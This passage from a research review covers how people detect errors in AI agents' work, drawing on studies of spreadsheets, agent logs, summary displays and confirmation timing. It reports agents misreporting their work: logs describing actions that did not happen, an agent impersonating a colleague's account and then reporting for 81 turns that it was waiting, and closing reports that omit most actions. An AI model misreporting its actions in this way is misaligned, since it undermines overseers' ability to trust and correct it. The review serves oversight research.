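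The same goes for the agent that copied thirty paper forms into a table. Checking each row against its form reveals rows that the agent invented or copied wrongly, and checking each form against the table reveals forms that it skipped. On a small set, the operator can do both in one pass by ticking each form when a row matches it, then looking for forms without a tick, which are missing from the table. The missing `ledger` job in the backup example was this kind of omission.

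Tracing each claim in an agent's closing report back to the action log takes much less work than looking for each logged action in the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a median of only four claims per report, compared with a median of 59 actions per session. An operator who starts from the log will not find most of those actions in the report, since the reports referred to only about one action in eleven.

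Most of these omissions are harmless, because a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the share of actions omitted did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, so a long list of unmentioned actions doesn't indicate bad work. An operator who starts with the log and looks for omissions in the report can concentrate on actions that changed, deleted or sent something, and ask whether the report should have mentioned them.

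### Why sound steps can lead to a wrong result

The sampling formulas treat rows as independent, but the steps of an agent's run depend on each other. This changes both how often a run contains an error and what a spot check can find.

If each of 59 steps is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a run contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{59} \approx 0.45.$$

An agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would still make an error in almost half of its runs, assuming its accuracy stays the same throughout. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula for the chance of completing a task, but also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. The paper reports that language models' accuracy does not stay constant and that they may correct their mistakes.

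The 45% is therefore a baseline, not a forecast. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on chains of dependent requests to online services, compared a similar baseline with actual results. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the subtasks when they came one at a time, so if its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of twenty. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skipped some intermediate checks. The paper's other explanation is that successes are correlated, so a model that handles the early parts of a task tends to handle the later ones too.

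*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds that errors are correlated across steps, but concludes that this makes long tasks harder than the independent model predicts. The two conclusions differ because correlation can help or hurt long runs. Suppose nine runs in ten are free of errors, while in the tenth each step is wrong 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of runs contain an error, instead of the 45% that the independent model predicts. But if one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, the average error rate rises during the run, and long runs can do worse than that model predicts.

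There is good evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step. In software tasks, where they had labels for every step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In tasks that involved using a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

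An early error is harder to catch when the steps after it look fine. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents, and found that the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, which would be about step 11 in a run of 59. If the agent reasons correctly from then on, a reader who judges each step by what came before it will find one wrong step and 48 sound ones that depend on it. A random spot check of six steps has a 10% chance of including the wrong one. If 49 of the 59 rows in a table were visibly faulty, six random rows would almost certainly include at least one of them.

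Wang and colleagues describe a run of this kind in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reader who opened six of those turns would see only that the agent was waiting, and would have to go back to the message to find that it went to the wrong person.

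An operator can't find every error by checking only the end of a run. Rahman and colleagues had each step judged on what the agent knew at the time, and 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a correct step. The error can also be only in the final answer. In *APIFlow-Bench*, 169 of 219 failed runs on twenty-part chains passed every check on the state of the system but gave a wrong final answer, for example one with a wrong value or a missing field. Nearly all of these came from two task families, so the share may be unusual, but an operator still can't assume that the answer is right because the work behind it was.

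An operator who checks a chain therefore has to read it in order, at least until the agent has settled which data to use and what to do with them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups too early, after which even correct steps may not undo the damage. An early error doesn't always spoil the result, though. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, after making a mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks, largely because failing tests exposed the mistake, but only 19% of the terminal tasks. If the data set is small, the operator can compare the final result directly with the source and find a wrong row whichever of the 59 steps caused it.

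## Experiments on people checking small tables, spreadsheets and analyses

The hit rate of 0.7 in the calculations above was an assumption. Researchers have measured actual hit rates by planting errors in spreadsheets and counting how many of them reviewers find. A person working alone typically finds 55% to 75% of the errors, even when every cell is on the screen and the person knows there are errors to find. The rate depends on the kind of error, the method of checking and probably how often errors occur.

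### Typing the data again instead of reading it

The simplest check is to compare a table with its source, as when an operator compares an agent's thirty rows with thirty paper forms. Psychologists care about this because their research assistants often type questionnaire answers into a computer. Many assistants use visual checking, looking back and forth between the paper and the screen. The main alternative is double entry, where someone types all the data a second time and a program lists every difference between the two versions.

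Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking or single entry without a check. Each student entered 30 data sheets. The visual checkers left about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry group and did not do significantly better than the single-entry group. For 66% of the visual checkers, the errors changed coefficient alpha, a common measure of how well the questions in a test agree. Some of these values were wrong by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

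These students were checking their own typing, so they may have misread the same entry twice. The number of errors left also depends on how many a student made to begin with, so it doesn't give a hit rate. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *Double Entry*, came closer to the operator's situation. They planted errors in an existing file and asked 101 students to find and correct them. After some training, each student checked 20 sheets of 26 entries by one of four methods. In two of these, either the student or a partner read the paper sheets aloud while the student looked at the screen.

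| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Extra time that double entry took |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud alone | 2 times as many | 34% |
| Visual checking | 2.4 times as many | 45% |
| Partner reading aloud | 4.7 times as many | 60% |

Double entry was still clearly the most accurate method in this experiment, but its lead over visual checking was far smaller than in the earlier one. The extra time is moderate for a small table: one that takes 20 minutes to check visually would take 29 minutes by double entry. The partner method did worst, even though it required two people.

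Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, repeated the comparison with 412 students and again found double entry the most accurate. But whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the paper records, and sometimes they introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a different person could resolve the mismatches. Some clinical researchers already work this way. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (2023) describes two people entering the data independently and a third reviewing the differences.

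A table can still contain errors when two typists' versions of it match. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (2018) reports that between 0.02% and 2.12% of the entries at four study sites were wrong before correction, and 0% afterwards. These figures come from the program that compares the two versions, so the 0% means only that no differences remained. To find an entry that both typists got wrong, someone would have to check the table against the original paper records.

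An operator can check an agent's table by double entry, typing the values from the forms without looking at the agent's version and then having a spreadsheet compare the two. The operator should settle each difference by looking at the form. Running the same agent again would be quicker, but it might misread the same handwriting in the same way.

Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on what the table is for. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (2020) found that double entry in four drug trials reduced the number of wrong entries but had little effect on the conclusions about how well the drug worked. A few wrong values barely change an average over many patients, whereas each wrong value in a payroll table means somebody is paid the wrong amount.

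### Spreadsheets with planted errors

Spreadsheets are harder to check than copied data because a cell can hold a formula, and the reader has to judge whether it is correct. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet whose three sheets held a payroll, a list of office expenses and a five-year projection. They asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to correct any errors they found.

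| Kind of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and other clerical errors | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Violations of company rules, such as overtime for someone not eligible | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry errors, such as numbers stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula errors | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

People missed many of the spelling errors mostly because they weren't looking for them. Most of the professionals thought these errors irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simpkin with almost the same spreadsheet, the students knew that it might contain spelling errors, and they found 66% of them. Without the clerical errors, the share of errors found in Bishop and McDaid's experiment rises to about 77% for professionals and 63% for students. An operator can get some of the benefit of knowing what to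 look for by listing the kinds of error that matter before starting to read.

Expertise didn't help with every error. One formula was supposed to give a warning when spending exceeded 70,000, the limit written on the sheet, but it used 7,000. 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

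People can also notice an error and correct it wrongly. When a formula referred to the wrong cell on another sheet, 38% of the professionals put in the right reference, and 46% noticed the problem but put in another wrong one. A corrected row therefore needs to be checked again.

Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and differences in coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number corrected. This is evidence for reading every cell, but it is somewhat weaker than it seems, because the researchers counted any edited cell as inspected, so correcting an error automatically raised a person's coverage.

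A 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues gave a similar hit rate. People found 56% of the errors on average, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). Experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones, which conflicts with the professionals' 14-point lead in Bishop and McDaid's experiment. Bishop and McDaid think this may be because Galletta and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of their expertise. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, the two groups also differed in the time they were allowed. The professionals had no limit, and the students had a one-hour class period. The limit probably didn't hold the students back, because they took 36 minutes on average and the professionals took 28.

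In a 1999 experiment by Panko, people working alone found 63% of the errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) notes that they did worse on longer formulas and took roughly 45 minutes to check a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. That is more than two minutes per formula, compared with the five seconds allowed for each row of the backup table. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) notes that people detect fewer errors when they inspect faster, and recommends sessions of no more than about two hours.

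### What a second and third reader add

When Panko's participants worked in groups of three, the share of errors found rose from 63% to 83%. Each person had first inspected the spreadsheet alone, and Bishop and McDaid report that the whole gain came from pooling what the individuals had already found. The readers can therefore work separately and merge their lists without meeting.

Bishop and McDaid estimated the gain from pooling in their own data. They took every possible combination of three students and counted the errors that at least one of the three had corrected, which came to 81% on average. If the students had missed errors independently of each other, three readers with a hit rate of 58% would have caught

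$$1 - 0.42^3 \approx 93\%.$$

Some errors are hard for almost everyone to find, so a second or third reader catches fewer new errors than the formula for independent readers predicts.

Using three readers instead of one still helps considerably. Suppose again that 30 of every 100 tables contain an error. If one reader with a hit rate of 58% finds nothing wrong with a table, there is a 15% chance that it contains an error. If three readers with a combined hit rate of 81% find nothing, the chance is about 7.5%, but the check takes three times as much work.

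*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) also puts the share of errors that a group finds by inspecting a spreadsheet cell by cell at about 80%, and describes the process as exhausting and expensive. Changing the method, as with the calculator in the backup example, makes more sense for catching the remaining fifth than adding a fourth reader to repeat the same inspection.

### How analysts check an AI's analysis

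In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people with data analysis experience check both the procedure and the data in an AI's analyses. They all worked at a large software company, and more than half were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. The analyses came from Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that answers questions about a data file by writing and running code. One side of the screen showed the AI's explanation and code, and the other showed the original table, the intermediate tables and the result.

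The researchers prepared ten analyses, eight of them with errors, and gave each person one to four to check. This produced 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. A practice task had also contained an error, so everyone knew the AI could be wrong.

In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the procedure and tried to work out what the AI had done. On 31 occasions, someone had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, and on 17 of these they then looked mainly at the data.

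Gu and colleagues list the patterns of behaviour around the moment when someone noticed a problem. In the 33 cases that fit a recurring pattern, people were following the procedure with the help of the data tables 23 times, following the procedure alone five times, and looking mainly at the data five times. People therefore rarely relied on the explanation and code alone when they noticed something. These counts don't show that following the procedure with the data tables works best, because most people did that most of the time and nobody was assigned to a different approach.

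People caught the AI's errors in different ways. Two saw from its explanation that it had carried out its steps in the wrong order. Another read the data tables and found that, when listing the five best-rated Nivea products, the AI had left out everything under the brand name "Nivea Men". Someone else knew from general knowledge that *Jurassic World* didn't belong in a list of Bollywood films. People also tended to notice errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. For a table of hotels, it wrote that it was assuming the column "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, and two people noticed that this was wrong.

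The AI's explanation could also mislead people. One task was to find how many different products customers had bought in November and then returned, but the AI counted the units returned, so a customer who sent back three copies of one product added three to the total. One person went through the original data by hand, but relied on the AI's explanation and code to decide what the answer should look like. The AI's result matched this expectation, so the person accepted it without noticing the mistake.

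With a small table, the operator can avoid this problem by working out the answer from the source rows before reading the AI's explanation. The study is too small and exploratory to show how much this would help, and newer tools may make different mistakes from those Gu and colleagues selected.

### When errors are rare

The participants in these experiments expected errors and found many, but an operator whose agent is usually right has less reason to expect them. In visual search experiments, people look through a series of pictures and say whether each contains a certain target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage scans, medical images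 and road scenes, and trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

There are at least two explanations for why people miss rare targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people sometimes get so used to answering "absent" that they respond before they have finished looking. This should be less of a problem for an operator who can go back to a row. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches where 10% of pictures contained a target with searches where 50% did, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Being able to go back does little to help an operator who hasn't noticed the lapse.

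The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted bursts of pictures in which targets were common and told people whether they had answered correctly. This also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

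It is unclear how far this applies to tables and logs, because the experiments used images. Comparing a row with its source is a more definite task than searching a picture. Checking 24 rows also takes only minutes, while someone in the 1% condition sees about a hundred pictures for every target. The experiments more closely resemble the work of an operator who checks one table every morning and finds nothing wrong for weeks. That operator may well catch a smaller share of errors than people in a spreadsheet experiment.

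A more reliable agent is still an improvement because it makes far fewer errors, even though the operator may be more likely to miss each one. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people would miss about 35 targets in 1,000 pictures if half the pictures contained one, and about three if 1% did.

### Planting errors to measure the reader

An operator can estimate what share of errors they catch by asking a colleague to plant some in a copy of the table, then counting how many they find. Using a copy keeps the planted errors out of the original.

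A single test gives only a rough estimate of an operator's hit rate. If the operator finds seven of ten planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Even finding all ten isn't conclusive, since an operator with a hit rate of 75% would do that about 6% of the time. Ten errors are also a lot for a table of 24 rows, and an operator who keeps finding them may become more alert than usual. It is better to plant one or two at a time and add up the results over many tables.

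The estimate also applies only to the kinds of error that the colleague planted. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, the same professionals corrected 85% of the rule violations but only 17% of the clerical errors, so a test with only one of these kinds would have been misleading about how well they corrected errors overall.

Planting errors is a less convincing way to catch more real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the idea with catch trials, which are extra images known to contain a target. Adding them did not raise the share of targets found above what double screening achieved. A colleague with time for only one task would probably do better to read the table than to plant errors in it.

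## Experiments on people checking an AI agent's record

People in the spreadsheet experiments saw only the finished work, but an operator can also read the record of how an agent produced it. Several research groups have tested how well people find errors with such a record, mostly using agents that operate a web browser. People missed between about a third and three fifths of the wrong results, depending on the experiment and the display. Clearer displays made people more confident and sometimes faster, but it is uncertain whether they made people more accurate.

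### What people miss in a full log

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a browser. Its log shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

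In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

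These figures are not hit rates, because the agent made different mistakes for different people, and some people noticed a problem but couldn't fix it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

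The one failed pizza order shows how a log can mislead even someone who reads it. The person had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Anyone could have found the error by opening the cart and counting the items.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of mismatch with other agents. In *When Should Users Check?*, they watched eight people supervise three agents, including ChatGPT's, on five tasks such as booking a trip and editing an image. The agents' most common error was describing one action and carrying out another. In one case, the activity list showed the agent clicking July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. An operator should therefore look at the screenshot to see what happened, though Magentic-UI sometimes took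 one before the page had loaded.

Few people will compare every description with its screenshot, because logs are long and repetitive. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip the reasoning that an agent displays, or give up on it, because it takes too much time or attention. Most of a log also has little to do with the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) took 96 runs by web agents and marked each step that a reader would need to trace or verify the answer, such as a search, a filter or a page with a price on it. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps qualified, or about three of the 12 in an average run. The rest were scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

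That 25% covers the steps that explain the agent's answer, which may not be enough to show that the answer is wrong. The agent's errors in the recipe task usually came from not scrolling down to the recipes in the appetizer section, though the heading was visible. Like the missing `ledger` job in the backup example, this omission leaves no entry in the record, so a reader can notice it only by knowing roughly what a complete search would include.

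### Flowchart, cited summary or list of requirements

If full logs are too long, a summary might work better. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. The first kind was a flowchart of the main actions in order. The second was a short text that explained the answer and linked its statements to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one met, and the agent's assumptions. For example, if the task was to find the price of a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. The full log was always available beside the summary.

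| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Summary with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People did much better with the list of requirements than with the flowchart, but each display had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six judgements about one time in seven. People also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the list, and they went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. This extra reading may explain some of the advantage.

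The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new people judged four answers with an ordinary Magentic-UI log and four with a new display that added a list of requirements and assumptions to the log. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the text and screenshots behind it. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks. People had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

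Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small correction for sample size. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For wrong answers that people recognized, the average time fell from 270.8 to 229.6 seconds, and the spread (standard deviation) was about 61.7 seconds, so

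$$g \approx 0.97 \times \frac{229.6 - 270.8}{61.7} \approx -0.65.$$

| Measure | Ordinary log | Log with requirements | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval for $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
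| Confidence, errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The paper's summary reports that people found errors faster with the new display, but the interval for that result includes zero. The interval for overall accuracy ranges from a medium loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the rise in confidence about missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. With five comparisons in the table, one such result could easily be due to chance.

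The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't help them find more errors. Correct judgements rose from 73% to 77% because people rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new display.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the right answers they accepted (5.05), so doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both (4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones), so doubt no longer helped. These averages come from only 11 missed errors per display, so the pattern may not replicate. But a plausible cause, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest, is that the list shows readers a column of green check marks, some of which were wrong. The researchers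 had marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log described it as met, even if it wasn't.

### Opening the pages behind the answer

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a system that shows the reader web pages instead of a description of them. A language model picks out the pages that the agent's answer depends on. HANSEL then opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant parts. In one run, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit chose the right filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A reader can see the wrong location on the page and change it there.

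About 80% of the pages the model picked were ones the researchers had marked as relevant. The model found 86% of the 211 pages they had marked, so it left out about 29, and a reader who sees only the selection can't tell that anything is missing.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people from a university. Each person did four tasks with HANSEL and four with a more ordinary display that gave the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the full log. The agent's answer was wrong in half the tasks, and people had five minutes to submit the right answer, either by accepting the agent's or by correcting it.

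On the tasks that people got right, the average time fell from 168 seconds with the ordinary display to 130 with HANSEL. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks estimated the saving at 43 seconds, and including the tasks that people got wrong barely changed the result. The recordings show that people lost time with the ordinary display by repeatedly switching between the answer and their own browser, and one person repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. With HANSEL, people reached half of their correct answers without leaving the display, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display.

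The gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. People submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL (82%) and 42 of 56 without it (75%). When the agent was wrong, the figures were 19 of 28 (68%) and 17 of 28 (61%). The study counted people as wrong if they noticed an error but couldn't find the right answer in time, so they may have caught more errors than these figures show. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale with HANSEL, a large increase given that the gain in accuracy was only seven percentage points and may be due to chance.

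Some people used the evidence pages as a starting point for checking the answer independently. Others checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without asking whether those steps were correct.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It can happen when people don't check at all, but many people in these experiments did check and took weak evidence as proof. In the study of the three summaries, the most common explanation for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One person wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others were reassured by seeing evidence for each part of the answer, though the evidence didn't show that the answer was right.

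A sensible process is weak evidence because wrong answers usually have one too. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Among the answers with a sensible process, the share that are wrong is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.85}{0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 28\%.$$

The reader has learned almost nothing, since the risk was 30% to begin with. By comparison, a full check with a hit rate of 70% cut the same risk to 11%. A flowchart is especially prone to this problem because "Open the price page, read the price, multiply by four" looks the same whether the agent read the adult price or the child price. To catch the mistake, the reader has to check something that would differ if the answer were wrong, such as the price itself.

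Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this failure in a larger experiment with a coding agent. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the tests supplied with the task didn't catch. They told participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 planted defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

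In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

People did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from not trying. But in 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In another five failures, people had such evidence but misread it, and in the last four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

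This suggests that the hardest part of checking code is thinking of the right test. With a small table, the operator can skip that step and compare every row with its source.

The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap must be the time it takes to make a fix, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors.

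People also did better after feedback. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three programs had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check than before, but they recognized the defect more often. One person said they had begun to suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may also account for some of the gain, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

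### When to ask for confirmation

So far, people have mostly checked a run after it was over. An agent can also stop partway and ask the operator to confirm its work up to that point. Seven of the eight people Zhou and colleagues watched disliked waiting until the end, because a single early mistake could ruin everything after it. But one of them also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

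These people tended to look at the final result first and, if it was wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model that uses the time each stage takes to decide when the agent should stop and ask.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, and a mistake spoils every step after it. The agent then has to redo step $k$ unless the first $k$ steps were all right. If the operator checks only at the end of $N$ steps, the agent has to redo an average of

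$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(1 - p^k\right)$$

steps. One of the tasks in the experiment was to fill a shopping cart in eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right and taking 20 seconds to redo. With a single check at the end, the agent redoes an average of 3.4 steps, which takes 68 seconds. With another check after step 4, a mistake in the first half can no longer spoil the second, and the average falls to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds. The extra check is therefore worthwhile if it takes the operator less than 24 seconds.

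This calculation leaves out the time spent looking for the first mistake and the chance of making another while redoing a step, but the full model includes both. It works backwards from the last step to find the stopping points that give the shortest expected total time. Each step can have its own chance of error, so the model can place more checks where mistakes are more likely.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents whose mistakes had been chosen in advance. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game. When people checked at the times set by the model, they took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Total time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred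 the extra checks.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference but did not report what share of the mistakes people noticed, which is the main question for an operator who cares most about accuracy. Most participants agreed that the extra checks reduced errors, but that was their impression. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

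The model also assumes that people always judge correctly when the agent asks. If someone confirms a wrong step, the model treats every step up to that point as right, so a later search for the mistake starts after that step. An extra check could therefore be worse than no check if the person gets it wrong. Including a hit rate below 100% in the model would allow for this and make extra checks less valuable.

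In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The strategy more clearly affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stepping in once such an action was visible. Interviews and comments suggested that people intervened when they could tell their judgement was needed, and that having the controls to intervene was not enough.

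There is some evidence that people's alertness fades quickly after the agent has done something right. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If the effect is real, an agent that often stops for confirmation and is nearly always correct may train its operator to approve by habit, much like the approval fatigue that Anthropic's engineers describe.

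### Do better displays make people more accurate?

The experiments with the requirements list and with HANSEL both seem to support the conclusion that a better display saves time but doesn't make people more accurate. The evidence that it saves time is fairly good for HANSEL, where the saving of 43 seconds was more than four times its standard error. It is weak for the requirements list, where the interval for the time saved includes zero.

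The second half of the conclusion goes beyond the data. Across the two experiments, people caught 32 of 52 wrong answers with the new displays and 30 of 52 with the ordinary ones, a difference of four percentage points. If every judgement is independent, the 95% interval runs from about 15 points worse to 23 points better. This calculation is rough because the displays differ and HANSEL's figures include only errors that people corrected as well as noticed. Still, the experiments can't rule out a gain of 20 points, which would matter a great deal to an operator.

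The experiments were too small to reliably detect a useful improvement. If HANSEL raised the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 60% to 70%, the chance of a statistically significant result with 28 wrong answers per display would be only about one in eight. Zhang and colleagues' lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence about whether the display works.

A decisive experiment would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. A hundred people who each judged four wrong answers per display would provide enough. Experiments of this size are feasible. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) collected 121 complete submissions, each covering 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the task required. Its researchers also registered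 their criteria for excluding data in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

Adding more people would not be enough if they all judged the same few errors, because some errors are much harder to find than others. In the coding experiment, people fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Each of the two display experiments used only four wrong answers. A display that shows the agent's filters may help people a lot when a filter is wrong, but not at all when the error comes from a page the agent never opened. A decisive experiment would need dozens of different errors, preferably ones that agents had really made, and would need to test each error with every display, using different people for each display.

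The experiment should also record separately whether people notice an error and whether they can correct it, since a display might help with only one. It should report how often people reject correct answers, because people made suspicious of everything by a display would catch more errors but also waste more work. Errors should be about as rare as in everyday use, whereas half the answers in both display experiments were wrong.

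Neither display experiment had a group that received only the agent's answer and the source, without a log, and researchers should include one. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many people redid the task in the browser, and the researchers think this may have evened out the results between the two displays. If checking the answer directly works as well as reading any version of the log, an operator with a small data set should check the answer first.

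## What agents report and what developers check in practice

People in the experiments above knew that an agent's work could be wrong, and researchers usually ensured that it was often wrong. At work, a developer may read the agent's closing message, glance at the changed files and start the next task. Records of real sessions show how much of a run the closing message covers. Interviews, surveys and company data give some idea of what else developers check, but they rarely show how many errors developers miss.

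### How much of a run the self-report covers

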